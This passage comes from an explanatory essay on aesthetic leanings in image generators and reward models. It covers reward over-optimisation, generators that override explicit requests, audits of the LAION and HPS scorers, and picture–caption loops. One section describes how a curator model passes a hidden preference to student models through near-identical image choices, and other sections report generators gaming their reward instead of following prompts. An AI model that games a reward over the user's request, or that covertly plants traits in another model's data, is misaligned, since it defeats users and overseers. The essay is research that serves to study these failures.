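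Hong and colleagues varied the reward more systematically by training copies of one generator, Janus-Pro, on the same prompts with different rewards. The copy trained with HPS as the reward, from the same family of preference models, made vivid backgrounds and striking, often oversaturated colours. Copies trained with an object detector, or with a model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt, made simpler scenes built around the requested objects. Since the copies started out the same, the differences in look came from the rewards, as the proxy view predicts.

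Whatever the reward, all the copies produced warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged bodies, including a person with a bear's head. One explanation is that none of the rewards reliably penalised these flaws, so they need not reflect a trait of the generator itself. The researchers assembled 202 pairs of images, using human judgement to label one image in each pair as clean and the other as flawed. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, and an aesthetic scorer did so in only 84.

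They then built a reward for the absence of such flaws, which picked the clean image in 161 pairs. Adding it to HPS training raised the generator's realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, so the flaws were at least partly correctable, but it also lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. HPS training alone had already raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45, so over-optimised generators can be better than their starting point on some measures and worse on others.

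Training can also change what a picture contains. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that began adding people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, because its reward model gave higher scores to pictures with people in them. The generator also shifted towards an anime style whenever the prompt didn't ask for realism. Early in training, the reward rose along with scores from PickScore, a second model not used for training, but the PickScore scores later levelled off or fell. PickScore is trained on people's choices, so the decline is only indirect evidence that people would like the pictures less.

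In an especially clear case from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the prompt asks for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball, and a generator tuned on HPSv3, a later version of HPS, adds a person the prompt didn't mention. HPSv3 still gives the picture a high score. Someone who didn't know about the reward might think the generator found the scene dull and added the person to liven it up.

Chen and colleagues use the term "preference mode collapse" for the loss of variety that comes with heavy tuning, when different prompts start to yield the same sort of face, layout and lighting. They argue that every reward model has biases and that optimisation pulls the generator towards them. In one of their examples, the generator responds to a prompt for minimalism with an oily, over-rendered picture, which a person scores low and the reward model scores high. When the researchers added the word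 "realistic" to the prompts of such glossy images, the reward model's scores dropped closer to human judgement.

Collapse can also happen without any error in the reward model. In the two-style example, the output became 95% B even though the reward model was perfect. When a generator makes everything look alike, an investigator has to check whether people dislike the shared look or like it slightly more than the alternatives, though neither finding would show that the generator itself prefers it.

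### Asking for ugly pictures

The cases so far mostly concern looks that the prompt left open. It would be more striking if a generator kept a look even when the prompt explicitly asked for a different one. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the position paper that criticizes generators for beautifying pictures meant to be unattractive, and it reports experiments measuring how often this happens.

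The researchers started with 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They took 12 aspects of appearance, such as lighting, colour and detail, from VisionReward, a dataset whose guidelines define a bad rating on each aspect for human labellers. For each caption, they drew two to four aspects at random and had a vision-language model rewrite the caption to ask for the bad version. For example, a request for a skier might become a request for a skier in heavy blur and noise. Ten generators then each made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt.

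In a separate step, the same vision-language model judged whether a generator had complied by picking which of the two pictures better fitted the rewritten prompt. Its picks agreed strongly with those of human judges (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The researchers also scored both pictures with HPSv3 against the original caption to measure how much conventional appeal the second had lost. If the generator made a truly ugly picture, the score should drop sharply.

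The most useful comparison is within Black Forest Labs' FLUX family. Flux Dev is the standard release, and Guo and colleagues think it has probably had some aesthetic tuning already. DanceFlux is Flux Dev tuned further on HPSv2.1 and on CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. PrefFlux was tuned further to follow complex prompts. Flux Krea has a separate history. Google's Nano Banana served as an outside comparison.

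The last two columns of the table come from a second experiment. The generators drew faces with a named emotion, and BLIP, an image-text matching model, scored how well the faces expressed it.

| Generator | Change in HPSv3 score when asked for ugliness | Angry face | Happy face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | −3.2 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| PrefFlux | −2.8 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| DanceFlux | −1.1 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
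| Flux Krea | −4.4 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Nano Banana | −9.4 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

When prompts were rewritten to ask for ugliness, DanceFlux's images lost about a third as much appeal as those of Flux Dev, the model it came from. In about 64% of cases, the image from the rewritten prompt was no uglier in the requested way than the image from the ordinary caption. DanceFlux had trouble with angry faces, and it also scored lower than Flux Dev on fear (0.33 against 0.50) and sadness (0.36 against 0.48). But it scored highest of the five models on happy faces, so its trouble with angry ones wasn't a general inability to draw emotion.

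The reward models leaned the same way. The researchers gave them the rewritten prompt with both pictures and checked whether they scored the matching picture higher. HPSv3 did so in 38% of pairs, worse than guessing, and HPSv2.1 in 57%. CLIP and BLIP, general image-text matching models of the kind several of these reward models were built from, got 91% and 97%. So the requests weren't too hard to understand, and the failure seems to come from the training on human preferences. HPSv3 also gave low scores to real art. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.9 on a scale where polished AI images often reach 10 to 15, and Munch's *The Scream* got 5.2.

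Not every tuned generator ignored the requests. When asked for ugliness, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore made more conventionally attractive pictures than its base model did, but its outright failures did not increase significantly ($p = 0.57$). PickScore had picked the right picture in 85% of pairs, far more than HPSv2.1. These results fit the idea that a generator overrides requests to the extent that its reward model does, but two generators with different starting points can't establish that.

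On the disposition view, a consistent tendency that overrides instructions is at least a good candidate for a preference. DanceFlux favoured polish across 300 varied prompts, in both faces and scenes, and did so when the instructions asked for the opposite. A person who kept making cheerful posters when asked for grim ones would likewise seem to prefer cheerful posters.

But the comparison with Flux Dev explains where the lean came from. Further training on an aesthetic reward greatly strengthened it, whereas further training on prompt-following left it roughly where it was. HPSv2.1 barely favours the ugly picture even when the prompt demands it, so a generator trained to maximise HPSv2.1 gains little reward for producing one. The mismatch between DanceFlux's output and the user's request was therefore already present in its reward model. The lean is a result of optimisation pressure and,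 whether or not one calls it a preference, does not go beyond what training rewarded.

DanceFlux may also have partly lost the ability to make angry faces or blurred skiers. The tuning formula implies that an ideal tuned generator would still make them, though rarely, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is never zero. But real training can also damage the ability itself. Drawing thousands of samples for one prompt would help distinguish a look that tuning has suppressed from one the generator can no longer make, and only a suppressed look's rarity could reflect a preference against it.

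### Tuning to one team's taste

Flux Krea followed requests for ugly images better than any other FLUX model in the study, even though its makers had tuned it to produce attractive ones. Krea, which sells image-making tools, released the model with Black Forest Labs in July 2025. In its announcement, *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, Black Forest Labs calls the model "opinionated" and says it avoids the oversaturated "AI look".

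FLUX.1 Krea's aesthetic leanings can be traced to the data its team chose. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the team first trained the model on hand-picked images and synthetic ones from an earlier Krea model, then tuned it on the team's own preference data. The team found that fewer than a million carefully chosen images worked better than large mixed collections, and that public preference datasets led to symmetrical compositions, soft textures and blandness.

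Krea deliberately tried to use mode collapse to narrow the model's range towards the pictures the team wanted. In terms of the worked example, it chose a low $\beta$ and replaced the 60–40 crowd with a few people who agreed with one another. This avoids the problem of averaged ratings, which give everyone soft pastels that are nobody's favourite. It also means that when the model avoids waxy skin, this reflects a standard that people at Krea already held.

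Sources disagree about which model Krea started from, and this affects how far one can trust a comparison with DanceFlux. The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea* (2025) says it was FLUX.1 [dev], the public release that the study calls Flux Dev. Guo and colleagues name flux-pro-raw in one place and flux-dev-raw in another. Weights & Biases says it was flux-dev-raw, a 12-billion-parameter model that Black Forest Labs supplied because existing open models were already tuned too much.

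The last answer is the most likely. Black Forest Labs says it provided a specialised base model for the project, and describes the finished product only as compatible with the architecture of FLUX.1 [dev]. The confusion probably arose because two models can share an architecture without one having been trained from the other.

DanceFlux and Flux Krea differ in both their starting point and their reward. On a conference poster, Guo and colleagues compare the two on prompts with a social message, such as a kneeling soldier under a blood-red sky. They report that Krea's pictures keep the criticism while DanceFlux's turn it into something polished, and that HPSv3 scored the DanceFlux picture higher in all 20 pairs. Some of that difference may come from Krea's rawer base, so comparing DanceFlux with Flux Dev, the model it was built directly from, gives cleaner evidence of the reward's effect.

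A raw model has had less deliberate shaping than a tuned one, but it still has a default style, which $p_{\text{ref}}$ represents in the tuning formula. Weights & Biases therefore can't be quite right when it describes flux-dev-raw as free of hardwired aesthetic biases.

Subtracting those habits requires the raw model, which companies often keep private. Krea released its successor model, Krea 2, in June 2026 together with Krea 2 Raw, a version from before the later training and tuning (Krea, 2026). Outsiders can run the same prompts through both versions to see which leanings the model already had before those later stages.

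### Preferences passed on through near-identical images

Even with a complete record of the ratings and the raw model, researchers might not be able to tell where a leaning came from. Models now help to choose other models' training data, and those choices can pass on a trait. In earlier experiments on "subliminal learning", a language model that favoured a certain animal generated strings of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to favour the animal too.

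*Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kim et al., October 2026) showed that a model can pass on a preference without writing or drawing anything, just by choosing between copies of a photograph that look almost the same. Developers routinely make such choices when they remove duplicates from a dataset.

The researchers first made four curators that preferred owls by training copies of a vision-language model on text-only dialogues in which the answer to every question about animals was "owl". They trained four neutral curators the same way, but with the answers spread evenly over eight animals.

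Next they took 8,000 COCO photographs with human-written captions and screened out any with owl content. They made eight variants of each photograph by trimming up to 2% from the edges, shifting brightness and contrast by up to 3%, adjusting the red and blue slightly, and saving at slightly different JPEG qualities. From each set of eight, the curators kept the variant for which they assigned the caption's words the highest average log probability. Neither the instruction nor the score involved owls.

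Fresh copies of the original model, the students, then learned to caption the selected images. Students of the owl curators and students of the neutral curators saw the same photographs and captions in the same order, and only the chosen variants differed. Finally, the students answered 128 text-only questions, such as which of eight animals they would choose to guard an imaginary castle. For each question, the researchers compared the probability of "owl" with the average probability of the other seven answers:

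$$\ln \frac{P(\text{owl})}{\text{mean } P(\text{other seven})}$$

They averaged this over the questions and subtracted the neutral students' result from the owl students'. In Qwen3-VL, one of four model families they tested, the difference was 0.362. Since $e^{0.362}$ is about 1.44, the selection had made "owl" about 44% more probable relative to its rivals. The other three families shifted in the same direction, by 0.089 to 0.326. The share of questions that students answered with "owl" rose from 28.6% to 39.1% in Qwen3-VL, by 1.3 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL, and by about one point or less in the other two.

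Caption training can by itself change a model's answers, so the researchers measured how large a difference would arise by chance. They trained a second set of neutral curators and compared the two neutral groups of students, which differed by 0.008 in Qwen3-VL. They also trained students on variants picked at random, matching the number of photographs on which the owl and neutral curators had disagreed. The owl curators' students scored higher in 235 of 240 comparisons.

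Image compression could also have explained the effect, because the owl curators in both Qwen families tended to pick variants with lower JPEG quality. But random selections with the same mix of JPEG qualities produced almost no effect in Qwen3-VL (−0.015) and a much smaller one in Qwen2.5-VL (0.045 against 0.198). Nobody yet knows which features carry the signal. A classifier used to identify the curator from the selected variants did no better than chance in two model families and reached only 60% in the best case, so people inspecting the images would be unlikely to notice the signal.

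Curators that favoured camels or oak trees also shifted their students towards these in three model families, and curators that favoured Ronald Reagan among eight US presidents shifted their students towards him in three families. In Qwen3-VL, students that had picked up the owl preference passed it on to a second generation of students through captions that never mentioned owls. This also worked once in LLaVA-1.5, but the result did not meet the researchers' criterion when they repeated the experiment with new random seeds.

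The result has limits. When students could name any animal instead of choosing from a list, they did not consistently name owls more often. Teachers and students began as copies of one model, and none of the four attempts to pass the preference to a different starting model met the criterion. The researchers had also instilled the preference deliberately and made it extreme. When only half of a curator's training answers were "owl", the effect was weaker and fell short of the criterion in every family.

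The experiment didn't test aesthetics, and the students answered questions rather than making pictures. Kim and colleagues cite a closer case, in which another team used generated images to pass a preference for a fruit from one Qwen-Image generator to another. A preference for muted colours or empty space might transfer the same way, but this hasn't been tested.

A generator's preference may go beyond what raters reward and still come from another model. If one of the vision-language models that filter images, write captions or compare outputs has a preference, a generator might inherit it even though no rater expressed it and no rule mentions it. The inherited preference would then pass the test of origin. In this experiment, selecting images passed on the preference only between copies of one starting model, so the risk may be greatest when a company uses a model to prepare data for a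 closely related one. The risk may also extend to less closely related models, since Kim and colleagues cite work in which sentiment towards an entity passed between different models through generated text.

The timing of the selection also matters. The tuning formula subtracts any lean that entered before preference tuning, because that lean is part of the reference model. But a lean can also enter during tuning, for instance when a model selects which comparisons to keep. That lean is in neither the reference model nor the raters' judgements, so it would show up as a residual preference. Swapping the raters would not remove it if the same model still selected the data.

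## Audits of the scorers that stand in for human raters

To find a residual preference, an investigator has to subtract the raters' judgements from a system's choices. There is usually no direct record of those judgements, because developers often keep the votes private and the raters never saw most of the pictures a generator makes in training. At best, the investigator can subtract the reward model's scores instead, but any errors in those scores will remain in the result and look like the system's own taste.

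### How the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor was built

LAION's predictor is unusually open to inspection because its code and training data are public. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann (2022), describes it in *LAION-Aesthetics* as predicting people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" CLIP, an image-text matching model, first turns the picture into a list of numbers, and the predictor then computes a weighted sum of them.

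Taylor and colleagues pieced together where the ratings came from using blog posts, code repositories and an unlisted YouTube video, which they found by searching LAION's chat server.

| Training set | Images | Median ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 photographs | 201 | Members of an English-language photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 AI-generated images | 1 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
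| LAION-Logos | 26,730 logos | 1 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

In the two smaller sets, a typical image's score is one person's opinion. The 50 most active SAC volunteers supplied 87.4% of that set's ratings. The photographs in AVA have far more votes each, but contest members were judging how good each one was as an entry on a set theme, such as skyscapes. The AVA paper reports that themes with negative emotions, such as fear, drew lower scores. The predictor has no information about themes, so it can learn to give frightening pictures lower scores in general, even though voters had compared them only with other frightening pictures.

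AVA also includes the full spread of votes for each photograph, and the photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional. The predictor learned only from the averages, which don't show that disagreement.

Schuhmann tried several networks before settling on the simple weighted sum. Some of the others predicted the ratings with slightly less error, but he thought the weighted sum produced the most appealing results when it ranked LAION's images. He also decided by eye how much weight each training set should get. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor was designed to the taste of one man. That seems a little strong, since his taste decided only the choice between models fitted to other people's ratings and the weighting of the training sets.

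### What the predictor kept and removed

Of the 1.2 billion or so images that passed LAION's lowest cut-off, roughly one in 1,900 also reached 6.5, the cut-off that researchers often use to pick out high-quality images. Taylor and colleagues compared captions on either side of that line using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for a word $w$ is

$$\text{PMI}(w) = \log\frac{P(w \mid \text{score} \ge 6.5)}{P(w)}$$

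It is zero if the word is as common among the top images as in the whole collection, and positive if the word is more common among the top images. Of the identity terms they tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest value and appeared in 15,706 of the top captions. Images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ people were more likely to drop out. Only 102 of the top captions contained "gay" or "gays", and none contained "non-binary". Images whose captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to stay in, while those whose captions mentioned Jews or Muslims were more likely to drop out.

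The predictor doesn't take captions as input, so these words only indicate what kind of picture it scores highly. Captions containing "woman" may often belong to studio portraits, and the predictor may be giving high scores for the studio lighting. The image sources give this reading some support, since sites where independent artists and photographers show their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, move into the 25 largest sources at the 6.5 cut-off. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare scores for portraits of men and women that were alike in every other way.

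According to Schuhmann, the first Stable Diffusion was trained on about 600 million images that scored 5 or more. The losses at a cut-off of 6.5 therefore overstate what that generator missed, although other researchers have fine-tuned generators on the smaller set.

Taylor and colleagues also ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Two Japanese landscape artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177. Nothing from the museum's African, Oceanian, Egyptian or Islamic collections scored that high. The researchers interpret this as an "imperial gaze", with the predictor rating art by white, western tastes.

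The predictor seems to give lower scores to photographs of objects, wherever the objects come from, which may explain part of the gap. The museum's European sculpture and decorative arts department had a median score of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and only one of the European department's 37,709 images reached 6.5. Taylor and colleagues accept that a bias towards flat, figurative pictures may be partly responsible.

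Their third collection, 81,444 images from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, consists mostly of western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s, so differences between cultures matter less. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that scored 6.5 or more. The predictor gave scores that high to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted French street scenes, but to one of 762 Picassos and none of 479 Dalís.

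Taylor and colleagues describe the predictor's taste as imperial, realist and male, and say it is more accurately called a measure of photorealism than of aesthetic quality. The evidence for a preference for realism is the strongest, because the preference appears within a single tradition of painting. They attribute it to the raters and the images they rated, since about 60% of the training images are photographs from the contest site. This explanation is plausible but untested. The predictor is small enough to retrain without the photographs to see whether Dalí's scores rise. According to SAC's documentation, its volunteers lean towards fantasy and the esoteric, so one might have expected Dalí's scores to be higher already.

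Unlike the evidence above, *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets* (Offerman, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, directly compares the predictor with people, though on a small scale. Offerman asked crowdworkers LAION's question about 20 pictures of buildings, and the predictor's scores accounted for 24% of the variation in the pictures' average ratings. The predictor's scores all fell between 4.4 and 6.2, while people used more of the scale. A narrow range is expected, because a model that minimises its error will stay near the middle when it's unsure, but it means the predictor barely separates a building that people love from one they merely like. The sample of buildings is very small, and the crowdworkers weren't the people whose ratings trained the predictor.

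### Professional designers against automatic judges

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison that uses graphic design, where professionals have trained opinions. Ten professional designers judged posters, logos, flyers and similar work by four current image generators, including Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 1.5. The designers came through Contra, co-author Ben Huffman's hiring platform.

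The designers worked in two separate groups of five. One group made an overall choice and also judged mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typographic craft. The other made an overall choice and judged whether the output followed the brief on colour, layout and text. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts. For every prompt, a designer saw the four outputs two at a time, without knowing which generator had made them, and had to pick one from each of the six pairs. This gave 480 pairs per criterion and 4,320 in all.

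Before testing any model, Zhu and colleagues checked whether the designers agreed with one another more than people choosing at random would. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two designers' rankings of the four outputs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{6}$$

The agreement score is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and 0 on average for random ones. The designers' average scores ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for whether the requested text had come out right. Agreement was weak on every criterion, though the statistical evidence that it exceeded chance was strong. On average across the nine criteria, two designers picked the same output in about 58% of pairs. This is close to the agreement the researchers calculated in the same way for people's rankings of sushi and films. The designers tended to agree more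 about fidelity to the brief than about appeal.

Weak agreement could mean that the designers shared a faint common taste or that they belonged to camps with opposing tastes. To distinguish the two, Zhu and colleagues looked for cycles, in which most designers prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in about 21% of prompts, and the researchers expected camps to produce more. The observed rates ran from 6% to 15%, so they concluded that the designers had a weak common ordering with a lot of individual noise. The test could still miss one designer with different tastes, because one vote in five can't overturn a majority that the other four share. In each group, one designer did agree noticeably less with the rest.

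Zhu and colleagues then tested nine automatic judges. Six were vision-language models that received the brief and both pictures, and three (HPSv2.1, PickScore and the LAION predictor) were scorers that developers use in training or evaluation. Each judge's score was the percentage of pairs on which it agreed with the majority of the five designers, so random guessing would score about 50%. They scored between 49.9% (the LAION predictor) and 54.3% (HPSv2.1). If the pairs were independent, chance would typically move a score by about 0.8 percentage points, and somewhat more here because pairs from the same prompt share images. HPSv2.1 was therefore probably better than random guessing, but only slightly.

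Zhu and colleagues put the human ceiling for these scores at 74.1%, the rate at which a single designer sided with the majority. But each designer's own vote counted toward that majority, so five designers voting at random would reach about 69% on the same measure. If each designer is compared with only the other four, counting a tie as half an agreement, the published vote splits give about 60%. By this measure, HPSv2.1's agreement beyond chance was a little under half that of another designer. That is a poor result, but better than the comparison with 74.1% suggests.

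The averages also mix two quite different tasks. Averaging the published figures separately for each group of criteria gives:

| Scorer | All nine criteria | Five aesthetic criteria | Four on following the brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 54.3% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| PickScore | 52.2% | 55.3% | 48.4% |
| LAION predictor | 49.9% | 53.5% | 45.4% |

The LAION predictor's overall score was close to chance, but it did slightly better than chance on looks and worse than chance on following the brief. Zhu and colleagues attribute the second result to the predictor never seeing the brief, but that alone would give a score of about 50%. On whether the requested text was correct, it matched the designers' judgments only 41.1% of the time, so the visual qualities it rewards must have tended to occur with faulty text in these images.

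Zhu and colleagues showed the vision-language models each pair in both orders. In 44% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model, the answer followed the position instead of the picture, and the researchers scored those answers as ties. When a model chose the same picture in both orders, it matched the designers 55% to 66% of the time. All six models had openly available weights and at most 33 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the large commercial models.

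Zhu and colleagues also trained a small network on the designers' choices. It reached 61.1% accuracy on pairs held back from training, about as well as another designer would be expected to do. Its accuracy was only slightly higher on pairs where all five designers agreed (65.3%) than on those where they split three to two (60.2%). This is odd, because a network that had learned the designers' shared taste would be expected to do much better when they all agreed.

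Suppose a company tunes a poster generator on HPSv2.1. In about 46% of comparisons, the scorer would reward the poster that most designers had rejected. If these errors were spread evenly across styles, they would largely cancel out over a long training run and have little effect on the generator's style. If they leaned one way, as the LAION predictor's lean towards realism, tuning would give the generator a house style that designers disliked. An agreement rate shows that the generator could end up far from designers' taste, but predicting which style it would drift towards requires an audit of what the scorer rewards, like Taylor and colleagues'.

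### What goes into an overall judgement

A scorer can also agree with people about which picture is better while relying on different features. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of generated images. For each pair, a rater used a five-step scale to show which image was better and by how much, first overall and then on six attributes: aesthetics, style, anatomy, visual glitches, composition (whether the right number of things were in the right places) and the presence of the requested objects. The study put the same questions to five general models from 2024 and used four specialised scorers for the overall comparison only.

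Two measures of agreement with the human raters, for some of these judges, were:

| Judge | Kappa, overall | Correlation, overall | Correlation, aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| PickScore | 0.16 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| HPSv2 | 0.13 | 0.40 | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Kappa is stricter here because it counts only exact matches on the scale, whereas near misses also raise the correlation. Parthasarathy and colleagues say that the models align well with people overall, but people aligned much better with each other. When college students rated part of the same collection, their kappa with the AI researchers ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 across the categories, and their correlation ranged from 0.75 to 0.88.

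The researchers then checked how closely the attributes were correlated. In the human ratings, the overall verdict was strongly linked to every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, so a picture with the right objects could easily lose. Aesthetics had one of the strongest links. People also tended to give similar answers on composition and objects. In GPT-4o's answers, aesthetics was still linked to the overall verdict, but the six attributes were barely correlated with one another. Claude's overall verdict, unlike the human one, was closely linked to the presence of the requested objects.

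Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that the models process images quite differently from people. Noise could account for some of the difference, because random error in two sets of answers weakens the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of answers, meaning the share of the variation in each that isn't random. If two attributes truly correlate at 0.6 and each set is half noise, the observed correlation is 0.3. Some of the difference may also come from the procedure, because raters judged all the attributes for a pair on one screen and may have given a picture they liked better marks for everything, while the models were prompted for one attribute at a time. Asking people one question at a time, and asking the models each question several times, would show how much of the difference remains.

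Some failures are too large for this to explain. When shown rendered human figures, half of them with impossible joints, a person correctly judged whether a figure was distorted 78% of the time, while none of the general models exceeded 52%. The models tended to classify energetic poses, such as kicking a football, as impossible.

Another test treated scores from a separate model, AesExpert, as the correct aesthetic scores for the pictures. A model trained on those scores had a correlation of 0.85 with them, compared with 0.67 for a human evaluator. The difference shows that the trained model had learned to copy AesExpert more closely, not that it had better taste than the person.

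Differences in weighting may not matter much for ordinary pictures, since good light, sound anatomy and a sensible layout often occur together. Preference tuning can produce pictures with some of these qualities but not others, so a reward model whose scores matched people's ratings on the test pictures may not match them on the tuned generator's pictures.

### Three sources of disagreement

When a system's choices differ from people's, the cause may be an error in the scorer, raters whose taste differs from that of the people now judging, or a disposition of the system itself. These can be written as parts of one sum. Take two looks, such as evening light and midday sun, and measure every preference between them in log-odds, the scale that the Bradley-Terry model uses. Let $s$ be the system's preference for evening light, $r$ the preference it would have if it had learned its reward model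 perfectly, $h$ that of the original raters, and $p$ that of a new panel. Then

$$s - p = (s - r) + (r - h) + (h - p)$$

The first bracket is what the system adds, the second is scorer error, and the third is the difference between the original raters and the panel.

Suppose the system picks evening light 80% of the time, the reward model implies 75%, the original raters chose it 60% of the time, and a panel of designers picks it 45% of the time. The gap between the system and the designers is 1.59 in log-odds. Scorer error accounts for 0.69 of that and the choice of raters for 0.61. The system's own part is 0.29, less than a fifth of the gap, so the full gap would overstate its independent taste. For a generator, even the 0.29 needs correcting for the reference model's habits and the strength of the tuning, both of which the tuning formula includes.

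Disagreement with people is therefore weak evidence of an independent preference. Agreement doesn't rule one out either, because a system's own preference can cancel out its reward model's error. A system might lean towards muted colours by about as much as its reward model overrates bright ones, and its choices would then match the raters' almost exactly.

The second and third brackets can be hard to measure. The contest voters behind the LAION predictor voted between 2002 and 2012, and an investigator can't easily ask them about a new picture. AVA preserves their votes, so the investigator could measure how far the predictor differs from them on the old photographs. For new pictures, the investigator would have to recruit people with similar backgrounds and ask them the same question. Where raters followed a written marking scheme, as the JoyAI-Image annotators did, new raters could at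 least use the same instructions.

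## What systems produce when nobody is choosing

Audits show what scorers reward in pictures made by others. Researchers have also repeatedly fed image systems their own output, and given them requests so open or obscure that the system had to fill in nearly everything. The same few looks tend to recur. This alone doesn't show that the system prefers them, because a look can recur without any part of the system comparing it with an alternative.

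### Picture, caption, picture

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a prompt, and the captioning model LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words. That description became the next prompt, and the loop ran for 100 rounds with no human involved.

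To get varied starting points, the researchers had a language model write one-sentence scenes, then repeatedly replaced the scenes most similar to the rest. They ran each of the final 100 prompts at seven temperatures, which set how random the captioner's word choices are, for a total of 700 runs.

Milton's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* describes one run that began with a prompt about a prime minister studying strategy documents for a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed a man in a suit against newsprint. By round 34 the picture showed a classical library, and by round 100 a luxurious sitting room with red sofas and drapes. Other runs ended on stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 endings into 12 motifs, which they call "visual elevator music".

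They measured how far each run had strayed by turning descriptions into vectors and calculating the cosine distance between them:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. After 100 rounds, the descriptions were about 0.85 to 0.87 from their starting prompts. The starting prompts, which the search had made as different as it could, were about 0.90 from one another. Almost nothing of the original scene was left, and the temperature made little difference.

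The figure of 12 is less reliable than it sounds. K-means, the grouping method, divides data into however many groups the user requests, and the researchers chose the number by finding where extra groups stopped improving the fit much. For single temperatures, this gave roughly 14 to 20 groups. If those groups had been clearly separate, pooling all seven temperatures couldn't have reduced them to 12. Some of the groups are also very broad, such as natural landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting. The pictures at a single temperature are better evidence of convergence, because a bridge, a lonely tree and a room with three tall windows kept appearing in runs that had started from unrelated scenes.

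The researchers repeated the experiment with every combination of four generators and four captioners, using 40 starting prompts for each. Every combination again ended on generic pictures. The choice of captioner accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from round to round, and the choice of generator for only 0.2%.

This doesn't show that the captioner determines the motifs, because the measure captures how fast the content changes, not where it ends up. The measure is also calculated from the captioner's words, so two generators could draw very different lighthouses and get the same score. About 85% of the variation was unrelated to which models were in the loop.

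Hintze and colleagues also let some runs continue for 1,000 rounds, though they examined these only superficially. Milton reports that the pictures were consistent after about 100 rounds, but some runs switched abruptly to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later. Hintze says it's unclear whether some motifs are more stable than others.

A loop of newer models seems to settle faster. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, paired Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with the captioner LLaVA-NeXT for five rounds. From early on, consecutive descriptions were typically less than 0.2 apart. In Hintze and colleagues' loops, the change per round took about 20 rounds to level off, at 0.13 to 0.22 depending on the temperature. Both teams used the same model to turn text into vectors, so the figures are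 roughly comparable.

However, Dogan and colleagues told their captioner to describe only the person's emotion or activity, which keeps consecutive descriptions similar whatever the models do. Small changes also don't mean that a loop has stopped moving, because they can add up to a large one, and five rounds are too few to tell whether it has stopped.

### Are the motifs favourites?

The motifs resemble a preference in some ways, since they recur across starting prompts, temperatures and pairs of models. On the disposition view, a tendency this stable is worth investigating further.

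A loop can also settle on common pictures without any preference. Suppose that picture $x$ and caption $c$ occur together in the training data with probability $p(x,c)$, and that both models have learned this perfectly. The captioner then picks a caption with probability $p(c|x)$, and the generator makes a new picture $x'$ with probability $p(x'|c)$. If pictures currently appear in the loop as often as they did in training, then in the next round the probability of $x'$ is

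$$\sum_c p(x'|c)\sum_x p(c|x)\,p(x) = \sum_c p(x'|c)\,p(c) = p(x')$$

The frequencies stay the same, and a loop will drift towards them and lose all trace of its starting point as long as every picture can eventually lead to every other. Something similar happens with people. Hintze and colleagues cite experiments in which each person learned a mathematical relationship from the previous person's answers. The chain drifted towards the kind of relationship people expect, such as a straight line sloping upwards, whatever relationship it began with.

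The formula explains why a run loses its original subject, but not why the results are so alike. Two perfect models would eventually produce as much variety as the training data contain. Real generators produce less, partly because a setting called guidance pushes each picture towards what is most typical of its caption. Hintze and colleagues left guidance at its default value. If each round makes the scene a little more typical, a hundred rounds could turn any building with pointed windows into a gothic cathedral.

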